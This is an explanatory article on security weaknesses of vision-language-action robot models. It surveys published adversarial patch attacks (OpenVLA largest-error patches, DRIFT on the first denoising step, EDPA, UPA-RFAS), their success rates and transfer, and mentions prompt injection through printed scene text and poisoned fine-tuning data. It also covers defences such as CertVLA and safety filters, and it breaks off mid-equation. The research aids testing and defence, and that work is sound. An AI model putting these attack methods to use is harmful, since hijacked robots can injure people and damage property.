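# Security gaps in vision-language-action robot models and how to test for them before deployment

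## How vision-language-action models work and where an attacker can reach them

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot's motors. Developers build one by further training a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, on recordings of robots at work. Google's RT-2 established this approach in 2023 by treating robot actions as extra words in the model's vocabulary. By late 2026, companies were running VLA models on car production lines, in warehouses and in at least one wheel loader. Because these models control movement, a wrong output can break something or hurt someone before anyone has reviewed it. Judging that risk requires some knowledge of the model's inputs and outputs and who can access them.

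### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose a robot arm at a table receives the instruction "put the block in the bowl". A camera photographs the table, and a visual encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Most VLA models take this encoder from systems such as CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match pictures with captions, so the vectors already correspond roughly to words like "block" and "bowl". Robot developers usually freeze the encoder or retrain it only lightly, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026). A small adapter converts the patch vectors into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and instruction as one sequence. The encoder and language model together are called the backbone.

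An action head turns the backbone's output into a command. In OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a command has seven parts: three numbers that change the hand's position, three that change its rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). The robot's low-level controller converts these into joint movements. The camera then takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the block is in the bowl.

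Written as mathematics, the model is a policy, a conditional distribution over actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $l$ is the instruction, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed so far. Each observation $o_t = (v_t, s_t)$ consists of the images $v_t$ and, in some models, a reading $s_t$ of the robot's joints. Many models use only the latest observation. The policy is a distribution because a task often has several good next moves. For example, the hand can pass to the left or right of the bowl.

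The model learns by imitation. People steer robots by remote control, software records what the cameras and joints registered and what the operator did, and someone labels each recording with an instruction. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\, l_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and demonstration $i$ has the instruction $l_i$ and lasts $T_i$ steps. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the human operator did. The formula has no term for collisions or force, so whatever caution the policy learns at this stage comes from the demonstrations.

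The training demonstrations come from many contributors. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known collection, pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot, and OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 of them. A robot's owner typically adapts such a model with a smaller dataset, often using LoRA. This method trains small added matrices and leaves most of the original weights unchanged.

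### Three kinds of action head

The oldest kind of head produces tokens, the units in which a language model writes. OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven values into 256 bins and predicts a bin number for each. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the general form: a sequence of tokens $q_1, \dots, q_L$ has probability

$$p(q_{1:L} \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(q_i \mid q_{<i},\, c)$$

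where $c$ is the context from the backbone. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them in order. Ten commands of seven values make 70 tokens, and that is slow for a moving arm. A tokenizer called FAST shortens the sequence by compressing it with a discrete cosine transform, the same mathematics that JPEG uses on photographs.

A regression head predicts the numbers directly, all at once. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA, works this way, and its training penalises the absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated values. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the best prediction under this penalty is the median of each coordinate taken separately. This works when there is one right move, but if half the demonstrators went left around an obstacle and half went right, the prediction can fall between the two paths.

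Flow matching deals with this by starting from random noise. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $k$:

$$a^{k} = k\,\epsilon + (1-k)\,a$$

The head learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - a$, which points from the action to the noise. At run time it starts from pure noise at $k=1$ and takes several small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches a finished action at $k=0$. Different noise samples can lead to different valid actions, such as left or right. Diffusion heads are similar and also remove noise step by step.

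The π series from the American company Physical Intelligence, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and the compact SmolVLA all use flow matching. The newer π0.7 joins a 4-billion-parameter backbone to a separate 860-million-parameter "action expert", according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Some designs are hybrids, such as TBD-VLA, which predicts tokens but fills them in a block at a time using a diffusion-like process.

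Recent work has moved towards the noise-based heads, and *ActionCache* (2026) describes flow-based models as a prominent class. Security research has lagged behind. Li and colleagues found that most published attacks and defences focused mainly on OpenVLA, a token model from 2024. Results on OpenVLA may not carry over to flow-matching models, so readers need to check which kind of model each study used.

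### Chunks, poses and joint readings

Many VLA models predict an action chunk, a sequence of future commands, from a single observation. The robot carries out the chunk before the model processes a new image. This saves computation and makes the motion smoother, but the arm moves on old information until the chunk ends. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran every model they tested with a horizon of ten commands. At 20 commands a second, the rate *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) gives for its tests in the same simulator, the arm would move for half a second before the model processed a new image.

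A command also needs a reference point. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) defines three common choices. A *delta* command specifies how far to move the hand from where it is now. A *relative* command gives a target measured from where the hand was when the model made its prediction. An *absolute* command gives a target in a fixed frame, such as the robot's base. If $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the hand's pose at prediction time and $T_t$ is the target pose, the relative command is $T_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\,T_t$. Papers use these names loosely. Wang and colleagues call OpenVLA's position changes relative, which makes no difference there because delta and relative commands are the same when the model predicts one step at a time.

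The choice of command type affects whether the arm recovers from a disturbance. Suppose a chunk of ten commands should carry the block 10 centimetres to the right, 1 centimetre per command, and on the third command the hand catches on the bowl and loses half a centimetre. With delta commands, every later position is half a centimetre short, and the chunk ends at 9.5. With relative or absolute commands, the fourth target is still 4 centimetres from the start, so the arm makes up the loss. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) draws the same contrast and names π0 as a model with absolute joint targets. Delta commands are still useful because they pool well across different robots. Relative commands may avoid the drift. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested relative commands under the name "chunkwise delta", with each target measured from the pose at the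 start of the chunk, and they beat absolute commands on every platform and task setting in its experiments. The convention can differ between releases of the same model family, so a tester should look it up for the exact version on the robot.

The last design choice is whether to give the model proprioception, the robot's reading of its own joint positions, hand pose and gripper state. RT-2 works from images alone. π0 and GR00T also take the joint state. This helps when the arm blocks the camera's view of the hand, but it adds another input that can be wrong.

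### Who runs these models in late 2026

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In a pilot on active Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reported a 96% success rate. Only Google's robotics partners have access to the model. It runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, so commands arrive with some delay.

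Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a customer uploads demonstrations, fine-tunes a π model on the company's computers, and runs it over the internet. Most of the applications it shows used cloud-hosted models, and some had network connection problems. One of the company's partners, Actor, has a wheel loader that fills dump trucks on a commercial site in Utah with no operator inside. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) reports that Robot.com has also put Physical Intelligence's AI into a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes. Nomagic (2026) has put VLA models into live warehouse operations for the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron, where its robots also work nights and Sundays.

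### How other robots divide the work

Before VLA models, engineers mostly built robots from separate modules. In such a robot, one module finds a block and reports its coordinates, a second plans a path to it, and a third makes the joints follow the path. An engineer can read what passes between modules and check that the coordinates are on the table and the path clears the shelf. A VLA model has no such intermediate step between image and command. Its skill is stored in what *Weights or Skills?* (2026) calls "frozen weights", not in a program that someone can inspect. Checks on the output, such as limits on speed or reach, work for both designs.

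Another design uses a language model to choose from a fixed list of skills. SayCan, an early example from Google, selected the skills, and other programs moved the robot. An attacker who fools such a planner can make the robot use the wrong skill or use skills in the wrong order, but only skills on the list. Experiments on planners are therefore weak evidence of how a VLA model reacts to a doctored image.

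Commercial systems increasingly combine a reasoning model with a VLA model. In the Gemini Robotics 2 release of July 2026, a reasoning model called ER 2 talks to people, breaks a job into steps and tracks progress, while a VLA model controls the robot's movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). An instruction to such a robot passes through both models, which can fail in different ways.

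### Seven points of access

The attack surface of a VLA robot is every input, stored file or connection that someone could use to change what the robot does. This surface has seven main parts.

| Point of access | What an attacker would change | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, printed surfaces or lighting in view | A way to put something in front of the robot; no login |
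| Camera | The image on its way to the model | Control of the camera, its software or its data link |
| Instruction | The words the model receives | Permission to speak or type to the robot, or control of software that relays instructions |
| State reading | Reported joint positions, hand pose or gripper state | Access to the sensors or the robot's internal network |
| Training data | Demonstrations or their labels | A chance to contribute data that the developer will use, or write access to the dataset |
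| Stored weights | The model's learned numbers | Write access to the file or the memory that holds it, or a way to pass off an altered copy as genuine |
| Command channel | Commands after the model has produced them | A position on the link between the model and the motor controller |

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to the robot. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights, typically to calculate which small change to the input would do the most damage. A black-box attack works without access to the weights. A transfer attack is a black-box attack developed on one model, usually a public one, and used against another. In a white-box attack, Wang and colleagues used OpenVLA's weights to optimise an adversarial patch, a small coloured square that makes the model act wrongly. An attacker then only has to print the patch and place it in the camera's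 view, so the hard part of attacking an open model can be done away from the robot. All seven models that Chen and colleagues tested have public weights, but Gemini does not, so an outsider can use only black-box methods against it.

The risks also depend on where the model runs. Cloud hosting keeps the weights from customers but sends commands to the robot over the internet. Google's on-device model needs no connection, but its weights are stored on a machine that people in the building can physically reach. A fine-tuning service also exposes the model to attack through its training data. Li and colleagues describe how someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model by submitting a poisoned dataset, without ever having access to the full weights. The attacker is more likely to be a contractor who records the demonstrations, or an intruder who alters them before the upload, than the customer,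 who has little reason to poison its own robot.

Attackers need very different levels of access to use these points. Someone who controls the command channel can send any movement without fooling the model. Someone who can overwrite the weights could install a different model, so subtle tampering mainly helps avoid detection. Attacks through the scene or the instruction require the least access, and anyone who walks past a robot working among the public can reach both.

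### Attack, accident and misuse

An *attack* is a deliberate change that the robot's operator did not authorise. An *accident* can produce the same change without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from everyday faults, which enter at many of the same points as attacks: a splash on the lens, a speech recogniser that garbles the instruction, noise in the joint sensors, or a command that arrives late or never. But an attacker can search for the worst case, so a robot that copes with random splashes may still fail against an attacker's patch of the same size.

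*Misuse* occurs when an authorised user asks the robot to do something harmful, such as dropping the block on a colleague's hand. A jailbreak, an order worded to get round a system's rules, is misuse when it comes from the user and an attack when an outsider inserts it. Greater accuracy doesn't prevent misuse, because a more capable robot carries out harmful orders more reliably.

### LIBERO, the common test bench

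Most published measurements come from LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. Researchers generally use four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which object the arm must handle, and LIBERO-Goal varies what the arm must do with them. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, mixes objects and layouts in tasks with several stages. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the goal has been met, for instance whether the block is in the bowl.

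Clean success is the share of tasks a model completes without any disturbance. Chen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, 200 in total, and stopped each attempt after 220 steps.

| Model | Action head | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 97.0% |
| TBD-VLA | Tokens, filled in by blocks | 95.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Flow matching | 95.0% |
| AVA-VLA | Continuous prediction | 95.0% |
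| CogACT | Diffusion | 94.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 92.5% |
| UniVLA | Decodes a learned action code into commands | 79.0% |

These scores are high partly because researchers usually train a version of the model on LIBERO's own demonstrations before they test it. Wang and colleagues used four versions of OpenVLA, one for each suite. The ranking near the top is also uncertain, since TBD-VLA and CogACT differ by only three attempts out of 200, or 1.5 percentage points.

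## What follows from the architecture before any experiment

Without running a VLA model, a reader who knows how it is built can predict several of its weaknesses and work out which guarantees are possible. This helps a tester decide what to test, but the size of any effect has to be measured.

### What the design predicts

The instruction and the camera image enter the backbone together, and no separate channel marks the operator's words as orders and the words on a cardboard box as scenery, so the model has to learn the difference from its training data. A prediction from this design is that printed text in the scene can change what the robot does. Li and colleagues add that the model inherits the known weaknesses of language models from its backbone, including prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as an order. The prediction may fail for a model that has learned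 to ignore most wording after fine-tuning on a handful of tasks, because it will probably ignore a printed order too.

Many robots run models fine-tuned from the same few public checkpoints (saved sets of weights), which should make transfer attacks easier. Experiments with camera images have tested this directly.

A model also needs the position of the robot's hand, and it gets much of that information from the image, even when it also receives joint readings. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, examined the visual encoder's features during patch attacks. Some patches produced features resembling a second robot arm at the patch's position, and others suppressed the features of the real arm. Every task depends on the arm's position, so these patches should work across tasks, while a patch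 that disguises a bowl should affect only tasks involving bowls. Because joint sensors measure the arm's position without the camera, a program can check the image against their readings as a defence, provided the attacker has not compromised the sensors as well.

Nothing between the action head and the motors checks whether a movement matches the instruction. The low-level controller moves the arm toward whatever pose it receives, and limits on speed and reach stop only extreme commands. A slow, smooth movement that drops a block into the wrong container stays within these limits, and a test that counts only collisions and violent motion will miss it.

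### How long the arm moves on an old image

Action chunks delay correction, and the delay is easy to work out. If the robot executes $H$ commands from each chunk at $f$ commands a second, it moves for

$$t_{\text{blind}} = \frac{H}{f}$$

seconds without using a new image. Ten commands at 20 a second take half a second. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, found that π0.5 handled moving objects best when it predicted about one second ahead, which meant 25 commands at 25 a second or 30 at 30 a second. A robot that executed the whole prediction would go a full second without new information. Most controllers can stop partway through a chunk and replan, so a tester needs the number of commands executed, which may be much smaller than the number predicted.

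Computing time adds to the delay. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give the average age of the image behind each command, in control steps, as

$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

where $L$ is the time the model needs to produce a chunk. The first command runs $L$ steps after the picture and the last runs $L+H-1$ steps after it, and the formula is the average of the two. With ten commands, 20 steps a second and a latency of 100 milliseconds ($L=2$), the average age is 6.5 steps, or 325 milliseconds.

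The worst-case delay is longer. Suppose the arm pauses while the model computes, and a person reaches in just after the camera takes a picture. The model spends two steps finishing its action chunk, the arm spends ten executing it, and the model needs two more to respond to the next picture. In those 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds, a hand moving at one metre a second travels 70 centimetres.

Wen and colleagues found that, in simulation with targets moving at 10 centimetres a second, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. LIBERO's ordinary scenes stay still while the model computes, so a high clean success rate there is little evidence that a model can tolerate latency when objects move.

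Replanning more often doesn't always help. On a real conveyor belt, Li, Han and their co-authors found that one fine-tuned version of π0.5 did best when it executed 5 commands per chunk and another when it executed 15. The second version hardly moved during the first commands of each chunk, so with frequent replanning it kept repeating its slow start. Running the model continuously while the arm moves can help more. In the example above, it would reduce the average image age to 2.5 steps but require many more calls to the model.

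When a model outputs actions in chunks, an attacker who corrupts one image can control half a second of movement, but a disturbance that appears and disappears between two images never reaches the model. A patch left on the table appears in every image, so replanning does not remove its effect.

### How small errors compound

A small mistake can take the arm to a state that few demonstrations cover, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound on the damage:

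$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a $T$-step task, $\pi$ is the model and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the model chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound assumes each step's cost is between 0 and 1.

The chance of at least one mismatch in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. Until the first mismatch, the model incurs no more penalty than the demonstrator. After it, the penalty is at worst 1 per step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying this total by the chance of a mismatch gives $T^2\varepsilon$, so doubling the task length quadruples the bound. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so no better general guarantee exists without further assumptions.

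The bound is informative only when the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, which is 0.5% for a task of 200 steps. At an error rate of 1%, it allows an extra cost of 400, although the total cost of the task cannot exceed 200.

A simpler calculation gives a better feel for the problem. If a robot has a 1% chance at each step of leaving familiar states, and the steps are independent, the chance that it leaves them at least once in 200 steps is

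$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

At 20 commands a second, a robot executes 200 commands in ten seconds. If each command independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the 1% applied to each chunk of ten commands instead, the chance of at least one error across the 20 chunks would be about 18%.

Real steps are not independent, since errors cluster around difficult moments such as a grasp. A robot can also leave familiar states and still complete the task. π0.5 completed 97% of its LIBERO attempts, and if every departure had ruined the task, the chance of a departure at each step would have to be about 0.015%. So either departures are far rarer than in the example or the arm usually recovers.

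### Why feedback can help or hurt

Recovery changes the mathematics. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

in which $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on states that the model itself reaches. The new term $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the block slips and a few corrective moves put it right, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the arm knocks a glass off the table, nobody can undo it. An attacker will look for the second kind of mistake, so average recovery from random errors is a poor guide to recovery from chosen ones.

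*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when plain imitation is trained with the logarithmic loss, which token models use, its error can grow linearly with the length of the task rather than quadratically, as the classical bound suggests. This result requires a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, one policy for all time steps, and a class of models that includes the demonstrator's behaviour. Human operators often fail the first condition, and quadratic growth can then return unless mistakes are recoverable.

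Continuous actions can make matters worse. A model that predicts real numbers almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so $\varepsilon$ in the classical bound is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures error by distance instead and proves that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the demonstrations, where a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. The result is a worst case for smooth policies with at most a simple kind of randomness. It does not cover chunks, diffusion heads or training on sufficiently varied demonstrations.

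Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough action chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without feedback from the model. They argue that a low-level controller tracking position targets can supply that stability. The argument suits absolute targets better than delta commands, because an error in one delta command carries into later positions.

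In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added one small error to an action in simulation and tracked how far the arm then strayed from its original path. One of the tested models was GR00T N1.5, on four kitchen tasks. When it ran its chunks without replanning, the error clearly shrank over 24 steps for fewer than 5% of starting states, clearly grew for 7% to 14%, and showed no clear trend for the rest. Over only the first eight steps, the error grew for more than three quarters of starting states, so most of the growth comes early and then levels off. Replanning at every step often stopped the growth but rarely reversed it. These results undermine the common assumption that a fresh image will correct an earlier mistake, but Goyal did not measure whether the tasks still succeeded, and an arm can finish a job slightly off its original path.

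### What CertVLA can prove

Some claims about a VLA model hold no matter how clever the attacker is. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee against patches of limited size. The attacker may replace every pixel in one connected region of each camera image, as long as the region fits inside a square of known size. The patch may show anything and may move from one image to the next.

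CertVLA uses a fixed set of masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. The masks overlap so that at least one of them completely covers any permitted patch. Each time the model must produce a new chunk, the software takes these steps:

1. It applies mask $i$ and records the action chunk $A_i$ that the model predicts.
2. It keeps mask $i$ in place, adds each mask $j$ in turn, and records the chunks $A_{i,j}$.
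3. If every $A_{i,j}$ is close enough to $A_i$, the robot executes $A_i$ and the software marks the decision as certified.
4. If not, it tries the next mask $i$. If none passes, the robot executes the best candidate without a certificate.

The proof rests on the second mask. One of the masks $j$ must cover the patch, and with the patch hidden, the image is the same as it would have been without an attack. The chunk from that image is therefore free of the attacker's influence, and $A_i$ is close to it. "Close enough" means

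$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) \le \tau\, Q_{i,j}$$

apart from a tiny constant. Here $d$ is the average difference between two chunks, scaled to the robot's range of movement. $Q_{i,j}$ reflects how much that pair of masks changes the action in clean runs, and $\tau$ is a tolerance set from further clean runs.

The guarantee covers consistency with an attack-free prediction, but that prediction may be wrong, especially when the masks hide the bowl. It extends to task success only if we also assume that every consistent run completes the task. The proof does not cover a patch that is too large, a second patch elsewhere in the image, or a forged instruction.

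A looser tolerance certifies more runs but allows larger deviations. In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues set it so that up to half of clean runs could lose their certificate. Under patch attacks in LIBERO with CertVLA, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks, all certified, while π0 completed 83.5% and had certificates for 61.75%. On a real arm running π0.5, a patch reduced success from nine of ten trials to four. CertVLA raised it to six, three certified, but ten trials are too few to estimate the benefit.

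The procedure requires a lot of computation. With $K$ masks, each decision takes at least $K+2$ passes through the model and at most $1+K(K+1)$. One tested setting used 64 masks, so each decision took between 66 and 4,161 passes. Even with only 66 passes, a robot that replans every half second would have less than 8 milliseconds for each, unless it ran many of them in parallel.

### Filters that keep the arm out of forbidden space

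A control-barrier filter takes a different approach and checks the command after the model has produced it. An engineer defines a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not, such as the distance from the hand to a zone around a person. For each proposed action $a_{\text{model}}$, the filter finds the nearest action that keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

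$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{model}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the arm may approach the boundary. Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres from the zone, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the model outputs a command to move 3 centimetres straight towards the zone. The filter reduces the move to 2 centimetres. On the next step 8 centimetres remain and the limit is 1.6, so the hand slows down and never enters. The filter leaves a command unchanged if it already meets the condition, which is why *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) calls such filters minimally invasive.

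*VLSA* (2025) describes a filter added to VLA models as a layer, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes one that covers several parts of the arm near moving hazards. A filter can check every command, including those in the middle of a chunk, so one with its own sensors can react to a person before the model processes another image. If the filter relies on the same camera as the model, one attack may mislead both.

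The filter enforces only the constraints encoded in $h$. A filter based only on distances can keep the gripper away from a hand, but it cannot determine whether a block belongs in the bowl the robot is reaching for. Developers can add rules about meaning, such as keeping water away from a laptop, but a person or another model has to identify the laptop and translate the rule into a region of space. The mathematical guarantee then applies to that region, even if it is the wrong one.

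### Why the size of an effect needs measurement

OpenVLA and π0 both locate the arm from images and have public weights, so patches should in principle work against either model. Wang, Li and Xu tested one published patch method, UPA-RFAS, on both. On LIBERO-Object, it reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 73% to zero, but π0 scored 97% with the patch and 95% without it. Another method, VLA-Hijack, cut π0's success rate on the same tasks to 25%.

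## Experiments that alter what the robot's camera sees

Wang and colleagues' white-box attack on OpenVLA was the first systematic patch attack on a VLA model. They pasted a patch over about 5% of the camera image while a simulated robot worked through LIBERO's tasks.

Each patch had one of three goals. The first was to push the command as far as possible from the correct one, the second was to turn the hand's movement away from the right direction, and the third was to make the model output a command chosen by the attacker. In these experiments the chosen command was zero, which stopped the arm from moving along a chosen axis. The size of the error matters because neighbouring bins in OpenVLA's set of 256 move the arm by almost the same amount, so a patch that only makes the model choose the wrong bin may leave the robot on course.

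Each of the ten tasks in a suite ran 50 times, for 500 attempts per suite. The table gives the average failure rate across the four suites under the most damaging version of each attack.

| Patch | Made from LIBERO recordings | Made from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Largest action error | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
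| Chosen action | 100% | 88.6% |

Wang and colleagues label the right-hand column "physical", but those tests, like the others, ran in the simulator. The random patch, which is the matched control, raised the failure rate by only about five percentage points, so covering part of the picture explains little of the attack's effect.

OpenVLA was so fragile to patches made from LIBERO recordings that the attack's goal hardly mattered. Even a generic attack, which only pushes the model away from the correct action bin, caused more than 99% failure. The goal mattered more for patches made from real-robot recordings. On LIBERO-Object, a generic patch aimed at one axis of movement caused 61% failure, while a patch designed to cause the largest error on that axis caused 99%.

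In the chosen-action results, holding the hand's rotation about one axis at zero caused a 68% failure rate, compared with at least 99% for each of the three position axes. Many tasks don't need that rotation, so an attacker can control part of the command while the robot still finishes the job. Testers who count only failed tasks will therefore underestimate such an attack.

Wang and colleagues also tried their largest-error patch on a real UR10e industrial arm with one webcam. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulation, the attack succeeded in just over 43%. They didn't report how often the arm failed without a patch or with a random one. If the real arm failed as often without a patch as the simulated one did, ordinary failures would account for more than half of the attack's apparent successes. The team saw erratic movements during successful attacks, which is worrying in itself,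 but without those comparisons it's unclear how much the patch added to the failure rate.

OpenVLA, now an old model, uses one camera, produces one command at a time and receives no joint readings. Newer experiments also cover wrist cameras, action chunks and flow matching, and in some of them the attacker has no access to the target model's weights.

### Attacking the denoising process

The largest-error attack works through the probabilities that OpenVLA gives to its bins, and a flow-matching model has no bins. With ten denoising steps, each update is

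$$a^{k-0.1} = a^{k} - 0.1\, v_\theta(a^{k}, k, o)$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction from the action to the noise, $o$ is the observation, and $k$ falls from 1 to 0. The camera image enters through $o$ at every step. An attack designed around the final command has to work back through the whole chain, and attacks designed this way had made π0 look much more robust than OpenVLA.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) argued that this robustness was largely an illusion. Their patch is optimized to change the direction $v_\theta$ predicts at the first step as much as possible. The attacker needs the model's weights to make the patch but not to use it. On π0, the patch covered 2% of the wrist camera's image, which they equate to a sticker two or three centimetres wide on the gripper. They made it from LIBERO-Spatial images and used it unchanged on all four suites.

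They compared DRIFT with a random patch, an adapted version of the largest-error attack, and EDPA, an attack on the visual encoder from Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their measure was the share of normally successful attempts that the patch ruins,

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attack}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

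which equals one minus retained success. If a model completes 90% of tasks normally and 45% under attack, attack success is 50%.

| | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Attack success: random patch | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Attack success: largest-error attack | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Attack success: EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Attack success: DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Patch sizes differ between the columns. All the π0.5 patches covered about 8% of the wrist image, as did EDPA's patch on π0, because smaller patches had too little effect. The π0.5 result for the largest-error attack is also unstable, with a spread across its three runs that is larger than their average.

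In DRIFT's experiments, a patch aimed at any one of the first six steps ruined nearly every task, while a patch aimed at one of the last four did almost nothing. Surprisingly, attacking the first three steps together was less effective than attacking the first alone, with average attack success falling from 99.8% to 77.5%. Tae and Lee traced this to conflicting gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that do the most damage at one step partly undo the damage at another. When they used an optimisation method that reduces these conflicts, the three-step and five-step attacks reached 100%.

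In another test, the model received an image with the patch at a single early denoising step and clean images at all the others. The error shrank at first, then grew about threefold by the end, so later steps can't be relied on to correct an early mistake.

In five attacked runs examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, whereas the undisturbed robot closed it at around step 46. The arm then moved through the scene with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. By Wang and colleagues' action-discrepancy metric, the error in π0's commands averaged only 8.5% of the largest possible error, yet almost every task failed.

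The attack also has a sharp threshold. Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could depart from a plain grey patch. With a limit of 5% of the brightness range, the patch caused at most 8.2% of normally successful attempts to fail, and with a limit of 10% it caused 97% to fail. A tester who stopped at 5% would have concluded that the model was robust.

These attacks all depended on having the target model's weights. A DRIFT patch made on π0 and used against π0.5 had an attack success of 8.9%, barely more than the 6.5% for a random patch of the same size. A patch made on π0.5 and used against π0 reached 24.7%. Someone attacking a model with secret weights would need to exploit something that model shares with a public one.

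### Sharing an encoder

EDPA uses a patch to attack the visual encoder. The patch makes the encoder's output differ as much as possible from its output on the clean picture, and changes how closely that output matches the words of the instruction. An attacker needs the encoder's weights but no knowledge of the action head or the robot.

When Xu and colleagues had access to each target model's encoder, they raised the average failure rate across the suites from 25% to 100% on OpenVLA, from 3% to 65% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 15% to 46% on π0. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have two cameras, so they used a separate patch for each camera.

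To measure transfer to models with unknown weights, which those figures don't cover, Xu and colleagues made patches on the base models and used them against the versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. Failure rates were 75% on OpenVLA, 30% on OpenVLA-OFT and 24% on π0, compared with 47%, 14% and 19% for random patches. On π0, optimising the patch therefore added less than five points to the failure rate. "Model-agnostic" means that the same method can make a patch for different models, not that one patch works on all of them.

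Random patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 21 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' tests, but patches of the same size raised it by only five in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues chose positions that left the objects and robot visible, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover important objects. This difference probably explains much of the gap. A random patch is a fair control only if it is placed in the same positions as the optimised one.

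### Sharing a feature space

UPA-RFAS, the method in Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, starts from the idea that related models describe an image in similar ways. When the team fitted a linear map from the source model's visual features to the target's, it explained about 65% of the variation. If such a map exists, a change in one model's features should produce a change in the other's:

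$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

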